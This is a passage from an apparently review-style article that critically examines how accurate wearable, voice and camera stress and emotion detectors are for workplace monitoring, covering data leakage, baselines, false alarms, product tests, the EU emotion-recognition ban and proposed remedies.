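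The employees also moved less than the students, as expected of desk workers, and this alone could cause errors in a model trained on students' normal days. Umematsu and colleagues also applied each group's model to the other group, but the groups differed in country, language and age as well as occupation, so the results cannot show how much of any loss in performance is due to employment itself. A cleaner test would compare students and staff at the same university, using the same wristband and the same questions.

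The corporate employees in Mishra and colleagues' data did set tasks in a laboratory, so the data do not fill this gap. The recordings can help to show whether employees' bodies respond to mental arithmetic as students' do, but not whether a model works during an employee's working day.

The case against using student models at work rests mainly on inference. Models lose accuracy between laboratories, between countries and between years at the same university, and a move from students to employees usually involves several of these changes at once. The inference is stronger because the general model for remote workers by Morshed and colleagues failed even on coworkers of the people it was trained on, and students differ from employees more than coworkers differ from each other.

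## Audits of how accuracy is calculated and reported

A model can do worse on new people partly because its original score was too high. Researchers can check for this without new recordings by examining how earlier studies divided their data, or by rerunning an analysis under stricter conditions.

In their July 2026 review of 34 studies in everyday settings, Sharma and colleagues judged that 19 had at least one possible source of data leakage. They separately examined 28 studies that trained models to predict changing states. In 13 of these, the researchers did not explicitly address leakage between participants.

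The two counts are slightly inconsistent. The 19 include five studies to which the review says the question does not apply, for example because they fitted a statistical model to all the data without testing predictions. The 13 include one study that the review's table marks as free of obvious leakage, and omit two that it marks as suspect. Either way, the problem may affect about half of the relevant studies, though some of them may have split their data properly and not reported it.

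### How leakage works

Researchers often cut recordings into overlapping windows. If each window lasts 30 seconds and starts 10 seconds after the previous one, neighbouring windows share two-thirds of their data. They usually share a label too, because the person gave one rating for the whole episode. If a random split puts 80% of the windows in the training set, a test window has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in that set. The model can then classify the test window correctly by copying the label of the most similar training window.

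Windows that are further apart can also leak information, because their features may identify the person or the hour. If someone was labelled "stressed" between two and three o'clock one Tuesday, while their watch's step count rose from 6,200 to 6,900, a model can learn to associate that range with stress for that person, even if the steps had nothing to do with the stress.

Leakage can be strong enough to make the sensor data irrelevant. In 2018, Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues rebuilt several published methods and tested them on two datasets (*Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*). One method used the previous 14 days of data to detect when a person's score was unusually high. Applied to students' phone data, it found 45.9% of the high-stress cases and correctly recognised 95.3% of the others. When the researchers replaced the phone data with random numbers,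 the figures were 45.8% and 95.4%.

This happened because the features for consecutive days shared 13 days of data. Even random numbers give similar totals when summed over periods that overlap this much. The method also smoothed the stress ratings over 14 days, so neighbouring days tended to have the same label. As a result, the model learned to identify the date from the features and predict the label that went with it.

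### The same data with different splits

In the table by Sharma and colleagues, the median F1 is about 0.67 for the ten studies with possible leakage that report one, and 0.70 for the nine others. Leakage may still inflate scores, since differences in the studies' labels, base rates and devices could be hiding its effect. To measure that effect, researchers have to split the same data in several ways.

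*Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 35 pilots on real training flights in a Cessna 172, a small propeller aeroplane. The pilots wore a wristband and a chest strap, and rated their workload and stress from 0 to 10 after take-off, a steep turn, a stall and landing.

The labels showed whether each rating was above or below the rating expected for that pilot and manoeuvre. Suppose a pilot's stress ratings average 6, ratings for stalls average 5.3 and all ratings average 4.6. The expected rating for this pilot's stall is 6 + 5.3 − 4.6, or 6.7, so a 7 counts as high and a 6 as low. A model therefore cannot do well just by identifying tense pilots or difficult manoeuvres.

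| Data held out for testing | Best macro-F1, stress | Best macro-F1, workload |
|---|---|---|
| All data from one pilot | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Random windows from a pilot whose other windows are in the training set | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| One whole manoeuvre by a pilot whose other manoeuvres are in the training set | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Across five models and both targets, scores averaged 0.22 higher with the random window split than with the leave-one-subject-out test. Leakage may not account for the whole gap, since a model can legitimately benefit from data on how a particular pilot reacts. But the advantage disappeared when Xu and colleagues held out a whole manoeuvre, which suggests that the models had mostly recognised the manoeuvre from its other windows.

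The last test was unusually hard, though, because it left only three manoeuvres for training and each pilot's four labels tend to split about evenly between "high" and "low". If the held-out manoeuvre is "high", most of the other three are likely to be "low", so a model that predicts the more common training label will be wrong. The low scores therefore do not prove that personalised models fail, but the 0.85 is still not good evidence that they work.

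The highest stress score for new pilots fell from 0.611 to 0.506 when the researchers chose the model's settings by searching within the training data. Another model was stable at about 0.61, but its labels require the pilot's ratings from the entire flight. It could therefore support a discussion after landing, but not a warning in the air.

*A Reproducible Stress Prediction Pipeline with Mobile Sensor Data* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2024) provides a second comparison, using a public dataset of 77 people who carried phones and wore sensors for a week while reporting their stress many times a day. Every row of this table uses the same features and type of model.

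| Test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| One new person at a time | 0.518 |
| Groups of new people | 0.562 |
| Later data from people in the training set | 0.588 |
| Shuffled data from people in the training set | 0.650 |

A researcher could therefore report either a near-chance result or a moderately good one from the same model. Eleven of the 15 earlier papers that Zhang and colleagues examined used the shuffled test. The two rows for new people may differ because the score on a pooled test improves when the model ranks a tense person above a calm one, a comparison that is impossible when each person is scored separately.

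The time-ordered test used less training data, which may explain part of the gap between the last two rows. A fairer comparison added half of the target person's data to the training set. The AUC was 0.552 with a random half and 0.534 with the first half. Ignoring the order of events still inflated the score, but by much less.

### Guessing the usual answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried predicting stress from the person's previous rating, without any sensor data. The AUC for new people was 0.570, compared with 0.518 from the sensors alone. Combining the two gave 0.568, so adding sensor data did not improve the prediction. The researchers raised the sensor-only AUC to 0.580 by trying many combinations of features and settings, but they chose the best combination by its test score, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

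A useful model has to beat simple rules like "same as last time", which are called naive baselines. Only seven of the 22 classification studies in the table by Sharma and colleagues reported any baseline. The choice of baseline also matters. If one employee is stressed on 90% of days and another on 10%, a baseline that always gives the same answer for both is right half the time. One that always gives each person's usual answer is right 90% of the time, but it never detects a change.

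DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) tested models against this second rule in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*. They trained a separate model for each person, using phone location data from 15 students in one dataset and 31 members of a university community in another.

| What the model predicted | Error when guessing the usual state | Error of the personal model |
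|---|---|---|
| Stressed or not, students | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Stressed or not, university community | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Happy or not, university community | 16.5% | 18.7% |

None of the models was significantly better than guessing each person's usual state. When the models predicted the level of stress or happiness instead, they did slightly worse than this personal baseline in all three cases. The samples were small, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. The baseline also had a slight advantage, because the researchers calculated it from all of a person's ratings, including those to be predicted.

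DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and found that only about 23% reported a personal baseline. They propose a measure called user lift, which is the error from guessing a person's usual state minus the model's error. For the students it was 0.1 percentage points. They recommend calculating it separately for each participant, because a model can do better than the guess on average but worse for some people.

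Tsakalidis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by giving a model only each user's identity. With shuffled data from 27 people, its R-squared was 0.50 to 0.66 on three scales of mood and wellbeing, compared with 0.25 to 0.48 for a model that used the content of their messages and social media posts. On new users, the content-based model's R-squared was between −1.1 and −4.7, far worse than guessing each user's own average. People are probably easier to identify from their writing style than from their heart rate, so the effect may be smaller in studies that use only sensors.

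Comparing a model with a new user's own average may seem unfair, because nobody knows that average until the person has answered some questions. A sensor that could estimate that average from the first day would be somewhat useful for finding people who are usually under strain.

### Accuracy when stress is rare

Of the 22 classification studies in the review by Sharma and colleagues, 19 gave an F1 score and 12 gave accuracy. Only three reported a measure that is robust to an uneven split between stressed and unstressed cases, such as AUC or balanced accuracy. Those three had modest results, with an AUC of 0.56 in one and balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.66 in the other two.

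Two studies in the review reported 100% accuracy. One recorded ten people for a day and was among the studies with possible leakage. The other was not, but the review gives its sample as 17 people in one table and three people over two days in another. If only three people were recorded in daily life, with one label a day, its score is based on about six cases. A model that is right 80% of the time would get all six right about one time in four.

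The study of 14 knowledge workers mentioned earlier shows that accuracy can look respectable even when detection is poor. For *Observing and predicting knowledge worker stress, focus and awakeness in the wild*, Soto, Satterfield and colleagues (2020) recruited staff of a large power and automation company through personal contacts. For eight weeks, participants wore an armband that measured heart activity, breathing and skin signals.

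The accuracy of 77%, precision of 32% and recall of 26% that Jack and colleagues list for the stress model imply roughly these results for every 1,000 moments, if all three describe one test with two classes:

| | Model says "stressed" | Model says "not stressed" |
|---|---|---|
| Person is stressed | 46 | 132 |
| Person is not stressed | 98 | 724 |

The model classifies 770 moments correctly, but 724 of those are moments without stress. It misses about three-quarters of the stressed moments, and two-thirds of its alarms are false. Its balanced accuracy is about 57%.

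The reconstruction may be too simple. Soto and colleagues report that precision was 25.9% higher than a random classifier's and recall 4.2% higher. If these are relative increases, the random classifier had a precision and recall of about 0.25, which does not fit a test where 18% of moments were stressed. The published figures may be averages over several people or several levels of stress. But recall would then have risen only from about 0.25 to 0.26, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim of "large improvements".

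F1 does not solve the problem when stress is common, since Booth and colleagues' 0.75 was lower than the score for always answering "stressed".

### From accuracy to false alarms

Suppose a company checks 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are stressed. The system has a sensitivity of 80%, which is another name for recall, and a specificity of 80%, which means that it correctly clears 80% of unstressed people. It raises 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31% of the alarms are right:

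$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}=\frac{0.08}{0.26}\approx0.31$$

Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. An employee who is unstressed all day has an 80% chance of no false alarm on a single check. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarm in ten checks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about 89% of unstressed employees checked ten times a day receive at least one false alarm daily.

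| Specificity | Alarms that are right in a single check | Unstressed people with a false alarm in ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 89% |
| 95% | 64% | 40% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 5% |

The table keeps sensitivity at 80% throughout, but a supplier who raises the alarm threshold to improve specificity will usually miss more stressed people.

Real checks are not independent, because a fever or a naturally fast pulse can affect all ten of a person's daily checks. If a person's ten checks always agreed, a specificity of 80% would mean that 20% of unstressed people got false alarms, rather than the 89% expected with independent checks, but each of those people would get ten. If instead half the workforce had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the other half had a 35% chance, the average would still be 20%, and about 69% of people would get at least one false alarm a day. The first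 half would average one every two days, and the second half 3.5 a day.

Dependence between errors therefore reduces the number of people affected without changing the total number of false alarms. It also makes repeated checks less useful. If a system reports stress only when at least two of three checks are positive, independent errors would cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 10%. If the same fever causes an error in all three, the rule makes no difference. A manager who sees repeated alarms for one employee may take them as confirmation of stress, although they could all have the same cause unrelated to stress.

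### Tests to pass before use at work

Sharma and colleagues propose a "model card", a standard form on which developers describe their participants, devices, labels, time windows, data splits, baselines and uncertainty. Developers would also give details of models that performed poorly. This would make leakage easier to spot, but a fully documented model can still be useless. An employer should also require a system to pass the following tests on data that the developers did not use to choose its features, settings or alarm threshold.

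1. It works on employees of a workplace that supplied no training data. A leave-one-subject-out test within one dataset is not enough, as *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* points out.

2. If it is personalised, it works on later days than those it learned from. When its features cover several days, the developers should leave a gap between the training and test periods so that no day contributes to both.

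3. It beats simple rules that use the same information. These include the most common answer, the person's usual answer, their last rating, the time of day and the amount of movement. A system that asks staff for regular ratings has to improve on what those ratings already show.

4. The improvement holds for most individuals as well as on average. The margin of error should reflect the number of people, since thousands of windows from 15 employees still describe only 15 employees. Xu and colleagues handled this by repeatedly resampling whole pilots instead of single windows.

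5. The test includes enough stressed cases. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* found that studies of students often gave insufficient reasons for their sample sizes. To estimate a recall of 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 62 independent stressed cases. If 10% of moments are stressful, that means about 620 ratings, and more if many come from the same people.

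6. Its developers report AUC or balanced accuracy, along with precision and recall at the threshold the employer will use. They should also state how many false alarms each employee would receive per week at a realistic base rate, and how unevenly these would fall across the staff.

7. It does not mistake ordinary work for stress. The test should include calm people who are climbing stairs, lifting, talking or working at night, with separate results for different jobs, shifts, ages and skin tones. Periods without a usable signal should count as failures to give an answer.

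## Independent tests of products and reports from deployments

Outsiders can test a stress detector without seeing its code. They can use it as a customer would, repeat the measurement, and compare the results with an established questionnaire or with what users say they feel.

### Cigna's voice test

The health insurer Cigna launched the StressWaves Test, a free online tool built with the technology company Ellipsis Health. Users choose a question and answer it aloud for at least a minute. The software analyses their voice and words, then gives a score and a rating of low, moderate or high stress. According to COVER Magazine's *Cigna unveils AI stress test*, the developers used data from more than 15,000 adults, and Cigna planned to offer the test to employers to monitor their staff.

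Cigna explains in a white paper that stress can affect breathing, the vibration of the vocal folds and resonance in the mouth and throat. These effects make it plausible to measure stress from speech, but they do not show that software can do so from a one-minute sample.

Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, examined Cigna's claim that its AI stress test was "clinical-grade". Sixty people recruited at Arizona State University took the test twice within ten minutes, in a quiet room and with the same type of headset. The intraclass correlation between the two scores was −0.106, whereas even a moderately repeatable test should reach 0.5. The spread of the scores implies that one person's two results differed by about as much as the results of two different people.

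Sixty participants are enough to rule out good repeatability, since the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.35 to 0.15. All but one of them answered a different question the second time, which may have contributed to the disagreement between results. This does little to excuse the poor repeatability, because Cigna let users choose any question and its marketing encouraged them to retake the test regularly.

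The average of each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the Perceived Stress Scale, which was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against the test, because the sample is consistent with a correlation of up to about 0.43 and because the questionnaire covers a month while the recording covers a minute. However, Cigna also told users how much pressure they were under "day-to-day", so it is reasonable to compare the scores with a measure that covers a longer period.

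Yawer and colleagues go further and argue that natural variation in speech limits how accurately any algorithm can infer stress from it, however much training data it has. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it tested only one product.

### Garmin's stress score

Many Garmin watches give a stress score from 0 to 100, calculated from heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. Garmin describes scores up to 25 as rest and scores above 75 as high stress. Siepe and colleagues tested this score on the Vivosmart 4 in their three-month study of 730 students and found almost no link with the students' own ratings.

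When a student's rating rose by one point on the seven-point scale, the watch's score rose by an average of 0.49 points. Going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would therefore add only about 3 points out of 100. The time of day mattered far more, with scores about 19 to 23 points higher at the later prompts than in the morning. The association also varied between students. If it followed a bell curve across students, as the statistical model assumed, then for about a third of them the watch's score tended to fall as felt stress rose.

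Careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same students also rated how well they had slept, and those ratings had a standardised association of 0.26 with the watch's estimate of sleep duration, ten times the figure for stress. But the students reported little stress, averaging 2.4 out of 7, and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. The association for stress might be stronger in a more stressed group.

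Garmin's stress score may be responding to pleasant excitement. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, 95 Dutch students reported their emotions five times a day for 28 days. The score was associated with moderate and strong positive emotions, but not with negative ones. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), plain heart rate tracked self-reported stress better than Garmin's score did, which suggests that the score's extra processing did not help in that comparison.

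Garmin had not replied to a request for comment when Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren’t That Good at Measuring Stress* appeared. Garmin's website already acknowledged that public speaking and running upstairs can both make the heart race, though for different reasons, and advised customers to wear the watch at night to improve the estimates. Garmin could fairly argue that the score measures physical strain rather than feelings, and Siepe and colleagues agree that it may still be useful.

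*Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* used the Vivosmart 4's stress score to monitor hospital nurses. The algorithm gives no score during physical activity, which prevents some false alarms but leaves gaps when nurses are moving. Posture and time of day may still affect the remaining scores.

### What the makers do not publish

Yawer and colleagues knew of no published validation data for Cigna's test, and the company had not disclosed which features of speech the model used. Cigna did publicise the size of the training dataset, but that does not show how accurate the test is. Firstbeat, which developed Garmin's algorithm, has published a white paper, but Siepe and colleagues found too little detail in it to reproduce the score.

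This secrecy makes odd results hard to explain. About 57% of the watch's scores were 25 or lower, with an abrupt break at that value, which is the top of the resting range. Siepe and colleagues suspect that the algorithm keeps scores low so that the watch doesn't report stress to users too often. If so, the watch may be more pleasant to own but less accurate. Outsiders also have to repeat the whole test to find out whether a later version works better.

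### Facial expressions and feelings at work

Software can classify a face as smiling or scowling, but people also smile out of politeness and scowl in concentration. *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews which found that expressions and emotions often don't match, and that the same expression can accompany different feelings. Much of the software is also trained on posed expressions, while people working alone at a screen show little emotion.

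The researchers tested a webcam tool on 15 employees of a large technology company for one working day. The tool estimated the probability of each of seven emotions and a neutral state, while the employees recorded their feelings in a diary about every half hour. The researchers sorted both records into positive, neutral and negative, and had 215 pairs to compare.

| How the researchers used the webcam data | Agreement with the diary |
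|---|---|
| Strongest expression in the preceding five minutes | 35.4% |
| Unusual rises in an expression | 36.3% |
| Unusual rises, adjusted for computer activity | 58.6% |

The diary entries were spread fairly evenly across the three categories. Random guessing would therefore have matched about a third of them, and the first two methods did barely better.

The third method treated a negative or neutral expression as positive when the person was typing or clicking more than usual and leaning towards the screen. The researchers based this rule partly on interviews with the same employees and then tested it on the same 215 pairs, so the 58.6% figure is probably higher than it would be for new people. The rule would also fail for anyone typing fast to meet a deadline.

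Some of the errors had simple causes. The tool classified one employee's yawns as surprise, and classified another employee, who was short and looked up at the screen, as angry. It also detected traces of sadness in all nine women for at least 90% of the day, but not in most of the men. Kaur and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier research on gender differences in expression, but it could equally be a bias in the software. A manager who saw the raw results might conclude that the women were unhappy.

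The next day, the employees looked at graphs of their data and judged 85% of the same 215 points accurate. They were judging the activity records as well as the emotion labels, and many had expected the tool to do badly. Even so, the gap between 85% and 35.4% shows why a customer's sense that results "look right" is poor evidence of accuracy.

### Thirty months of office cameras

*WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes a dataset from a much longer deployment. Four ceiling cameras filmed an open-plan office at a Chinese technology company from November 2021 to May 2024, as part of an internal wellbeing programme. Commercial software assigned probabilities to seven expressions, producing 733,780 records of 49 employees, none of whom were asked how they felt.

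To check the labels, two trained raters classified the expressions in 1,000 video frames, and the software agreed with them 88% of the time. This supports using WELD to study visible expressions, but it cannot validate the labels as measures of emotion, because the raters saw only the same faces the software did. Kaur and colleagues used different software that was about 87% accurate on its own benchmark, yet it matched employees' diaries barely better than chance.

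WELD has problems even as a record of expressions. The average probability of "angry" was 0.194, about four times the share of angry faces in two standard image collections. Sun attributes this to software trained on Western faces misreading neutral Asian ones. That may be right, but Sun also reports that the model was further trained on Asian faces, and confusion between neutral and angry faces is not among the three most common errors Sun lists from the check against human raters.

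Daily mood scores in the dataset also varied with the software version, which accounted for 7.6% of the variation, more than twice the share for the day of the week. A search for sudden shifts found one major break, on 2 June 2023, which Sun attributes to the software upgrade rather than a change in mood. The timing is puzzling because the gap in the data during the upgrade did not begin until 8 July.

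Sun reports that the scores reproduce a known pattern, with mood 43% better at weekends. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The people who come to an office at weekends may also differ from the rest, and three employees supplied 52% of all the records.

A model that used employees' first 30 days of data predicted which of 27 employees would later leave, with an AUC of 0.79. When Sun analysed how long people stayed, the model put pairs of employees in the right order only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Sun concludes that the 0.79 came mostly from differences in how long people had been in the dataset. A company that saw only the 0.79 might start treating certain new recruits as likely to quit.

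### TrustmeWatcher

TrustmeWatcher, a research prototype from October 2026, estimates wellbeing from computer use. In *TrustmeWatcher*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the open programs, typing and mouse activity of 17 office workers, who also rated their mood, stress and other states during the day. A typical participant supplied 18 working days of data. The prediction model runs on the worker's own computer. The study also uses a camera and an eye tracker, which workers can pause.

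The test was stricter than most. The researchers trained the model on each person's earlier days and tested it on later ones, leaving out a whole day at each boundary to reduce leakage between the training and test data. They also compared the model with each person's own average.

| Prediction | Mean squared error on later days |
|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 1.3 |
| Each person's own average | 0.85 |
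| TrustmeWatcher | 0.78 |

The model's squared error was 8% lower than the personal average's. The typical error fell from about 0.92 to 0.88 points on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference few workers would notice. The typical participant had only about two test days, and the paper gives no margin of error, so even this small advantage could be due to chance. The scores also combine seven outcomes, which hides how well the model predicts stress.

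The app also suggests how a different use of time might change the model's estimate. A worker chooses a target score, and the software moves time between activities such as communication and writing, in five-minute steps, until the estimate is as close as possible to the target. These suggestions help explain the model, but they are not evidence that spending less time on email would make anyone feel better. Yu and colleagues are still preparing the second phase, in which participants will use the app.

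### The European ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, and its recitals cite the limited reliability and generalisability of such systems. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with limited exceptions for medical and safety uses. An employer therefore cannot assume that calling a stress monitor a wellbeing tool makes it lawful.

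The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition. Concluding that a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting a smile does not, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The law firm Freshfields reports that fatigue and pain do not count as emotions, and that the ban covers only systems that use biometric data. Such data include facial expressions, posture and typing style. The ban does not cover software that infers emotions from the content of written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. A program that claims to detect unhappy employees could therefore fall under the ban if it analyses how they type, but not if it analyses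 what they write.

### Whether detection helps workers

Even an accurate detector may not improve anyone's wellbeing. The tests of Cigna's and Garmin's products compared scores with questionnaire answers, and the first phase of TrustmeWatcher measured prediction error. None tested whether users became less stressed.

A trial of support triggered by a sensor needs to test the timing of the support as well as the support itself, because a break may help whenever it comes. Researchers could randomly assign workers to receive prompts when the sensor detects stress, the same number of prompts at random times, or no prompts. Suppose stress ratings then fell by 8 points in the first group, 7 in the second and 2 in the third. The prompts would have helped, but using the sensor to time them would have added only one point of improvement over random timing, so a simple timer would work almost as well.

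For *Under Pressure*, Brun, Lucas and Becerik-Gerber (2025) interviewed eight office workers at the University of Southern California about recent stressful events. Six said they took breaks to cope, so a well-timed prompt might suit some people. But on-screen interventions can add to the load on someone already struggling, and the interviewees did not see all stress as harmful.

In some cases a break would not have addressed the cause of the stress. One worker was stressed because an untrained colleague had disrupted the equipment for an event, and she felt better as soon as her supervisor agreed to take the colleague off the rota. Two others were reluctant to tell their supervisors how they felt, and a system that automatically reported their stress would take that choice away from them.

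## Experiments with remedies

A stress model that fails on new people may have learned patterns specific to the people in its training data. Researchers have tried to correct this by adapting models to each user, adding information about the situation, and changing what the models learn from. Most of these remedies improve scores, but some need information that an employer would struggle to collect.

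### Adapting a model to one person

The simplest form of personalisation is to express a person's readings as changes from a calm baseline, as Prajod and colleagues did. This needs no stress ratings, but somebody has to know when the person was calm, and the baseline can go out of date.

Fine-tuning continues a general model's training on a few labelled examples from the new user. Retrieval is a newer method that needs only unlabelled recordings. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) compared the two on WESAD's wristband data. The retrieval system uses a large model, trained on other material such as speech, to convert each minute of data into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar minutes get similar embeddings. For each new minute, the system finds the 16 most similar minutes in the same person's record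 and uses them to adjust the stress model's calculations.

The table shows how well each version separated stress, amusement and neutral reading in a leave-one-subject-out test.

| Version | Data needed from the new user | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | No history | 84.0% | 0.77 |
| Retrieval from other people only | No history | 78.9% | 0.63 |
| Retrieval from the user's earlier data and other people's | Earlier recordings | 87.3% | 0.81 |
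| Retrieval from the user's whole session | All recordings | 87.9% | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning | About 8 labelled windows | 88.1% | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning | About 40 labelled windows | 96.2% | 0.95 |

Retrieval was five percentage points less accurate than the general model for users with no history, so an employer would have to start with the general model and switch later. Even with the whole session available, retrieval improved accuracy for only about 71% of participants, averaged over five runs. Simon and Chetouani also standardised each person's signals, apparently over the full session, which would not be possible on an employee's first morning.

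The gains may be smaller in real use because the windows overlap. Each window lasts 60 seconds and starts three seconds after the previous one started, so neighbouring windows share 95% of their data. When the system searched for similar moments, it excluded only the window it was classifying, so many of the matches may have been the same minute shifted by a few seconds.

Overlap could also explain much of the 96.2%. If the researchers chose the 40 labelled windows at random from a participant's roughly 740, more than 80% of the other windows would share data with at least one of them. WESAD contains only one stressful episode per person, so the result does not show whether a model fine-tuned on part of that episode would recognise the next one.

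The version limited to earlier data is the most realistic, but it had trouble whenever the task changed. At the first change, about 70% of the minutes it retrieved came from other people, because the participant's own record contained nothing comparable. A workplace system would have the same problem on an employee's first very stressful day. In the ETH Zurich field study, the best personalised model had a rank correlation of only 0.296 with employees' ratings.

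Some other methods avoid stress ratings by giving the model a person's age, culture or personality scores. Simon and Chetouani note that these details are hard to obtain and can introduce bias when used as proxies for differences in physiology. An employer would also have to justify giving staff a personality test to improve a watch's stress readings.

### Adding context

Context could help a model distinguish a fast heartbeat caused by climbing stairs from one caused by an argument. Toshnazarov, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *SOSW*, tested this with an ordinary Samsung watch and an Android phone. In their system, a laboratory-trained model turns each minute of heartbeat data into a probability of stress. A second model, trained on data from daily life, combines that probability with information such as activity, location, phone use and day of the week.

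The laboratory model reached an F1 of 0.84 on 26 people who rested, gave a speech, did mental arithmetic and put a hand in ice water. The full system reached 0.71 on 18 of the same people over two weeks of daily life. Both scores come from leave-one-subject-out tests. The next table shows the best daily-life F1 among seven algorithms for each set of inputs.

| Input | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat data | 0.66 |
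| Heartbeat data and movement between places | 0.66 |
| Heartbeat data and self-reported activity | 0.66 |
| Heartbeat data and all context | 0.68 |
| Heartbeat data and previous stress state | 0.71 |

No single kind of context raised the score by more than 0.003. The useful pattern that the second layer learned from field data was that stress tends to persist. The previous stress state probably came from the person's last questionnaire answer. If so, the system works best for people who keep answering questions. Every version included the heartbeat data, so the comparison cannot show whether the watch was needed. In the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the last rating alone did as well as the last rating combined with sensor data.

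The scores are also less impressive when compared with always answering "stressed". Toshnazarov and colleagues counted a rating as stressed if it was above that person's average. If half the ratings were above average, the constant answer would get an F1 of 0.67, about the same as the score from the heartbeat data. The best version had a precision of 60% and a recall of 88%, so with the same split it would have recognised only about 41% of the unstressed cases.

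The researchers collected 1,928 hours of watch recordings and 3,732 questionnaire answers but kept only 601 hours and 727 answers, or about 40 answers per person from two weeks with 12 prompts a day. They understandably excluded six people because their answers hardly varied, but some of those people may really have had two uneventful weeks.

The first layer may have learned partly to detect speech. In the laboratory, RMSSD was higher during the speech and the arithmetic than at rest, although heart rate also rose and stress normally lowers RMSSD. RMSSD did not rise during the ice-water task, which required no talking. The watch sampled the pulse only 12 times a second, or once every 83 ms, and speech and movement probably added to the error in RMSSD.

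### Looking for patterns that hold for everyone

Another approach is to train a model to ignore whatever is peculiar to individuals. Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, developed a method called HHISS and trained it on 32 healthy people in a laboratory. It has four steps:

1. It treats each person as a separate environment and penalises the network if the link between its features and stress differs from one person to another. This is called invariant risk minimisation.
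2. For each person, it ranks the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) by importance, which is the size of the weight multiplied by how strongly the error responds to it. It keeps only the weights that rank in the top half for everybody. Otherwise, a few people with strong signals would decide which weights survive.
3. It lets the deleted weights grow back during further training and repeats the selection, so that it does not discard too much.
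4. It also trains the smaller network on the original network's graded outputs, because yes-or-no labels alone encourage overfitting.

The table compares HHISS with ordinary training. Some of the tests involve people with opioid use disorder who take daily methadone, which can alter the body's response to stress.

| People tested | Balanced accuracy, ordinary training | Balanced accuracy, HHISS |
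|---|---|---|
| Healthy people in the same experiment | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| People with opioid use disorder, before methadone | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| People with opioid use disorder, after methadone | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Nurses at work | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Two people with opioid use disorder in daily life | 0.52 | 0.73 |

HHISS did better in every test, but it did not narrow the gap between the laboratory and the hospital. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.20 with ordinary training and by 0.22 with HHISS. If HHISS correctly classified 62% of stressed moments and 62% of unstressed ones, and 10% of a shift was stressful, only about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

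The much better figure of 0.73 in daily life comes from two people who wore a device for a combined five days and received three prompts a day. They gave at most 15 answers, so changing a few could change the result substantially.

HHISS can remove patterns that hold for only some participants, but it cannot detect a confound that all of them share. Task order was one such confound in the training experiment, where everyone did the calm tasks before the stressful ones.

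HHISS needs no stress ratings from new users, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. It does need a baseline for each person, which Xiao and colleagues took from about a minute of calm data. They acknowledge that it does not account for differences between devices.

### Pretraining on unlabelled recordings

Stress ratings are scarce, but watches produce unlabelled data all day. In self-supervised training, a model learns from such data by solving problems made from the recordings. A model trained this way on a large collection of data is called a foundation model, and researchers can adapt it to many tasks.

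*Pulse-PPG* (Saha, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used optical pulse recordings from 120 people who wore a smartwatch for up to 100 days. The researchers first hid two seconds of a recording and trained a small network to fill the gap with similar pieces of the signal. This network could measure how alike any two four-minute recordings were. The main model learned to give similar recordings similar embeddings, using comparisons within and between people. The researchers added labels only at the end, when they fitted a simple classifier to the embeddings and left the main model unchanged.

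Pulse-PPG outperformed PaPaGei, a model trained on clean clinical recordings, in 10 of 11 tasks. Its F1 score for stress was 0.10 higher in daily life and 0.15 higher on WESAD's two-class task. The daily-life test gave Pulse-PPG an advantage because it used other participants from the study that supplied Pulse-PPG's training data. WESAD is a fairer comparison, but it is a laboratory dataset.

The two models also differ in how they learn, so Saha and colleagues retrained their own model on clean hospital recordings from 18,210 patients. The version trained on field data again did better in 10 of 11 tasks, although its data came from far fewer people. This is good evidence that researchers do not need to discard noisy recordings. The comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, though, because the field training set contained about 40,000 hours and the hospital set fewer than 13,000.

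Saha and colleagues left the noise in because movement artifacts contain information about what a person is doing. This should help a model recognise walking, but the model could also learn a link between an activity and stress that may not hold in another job.

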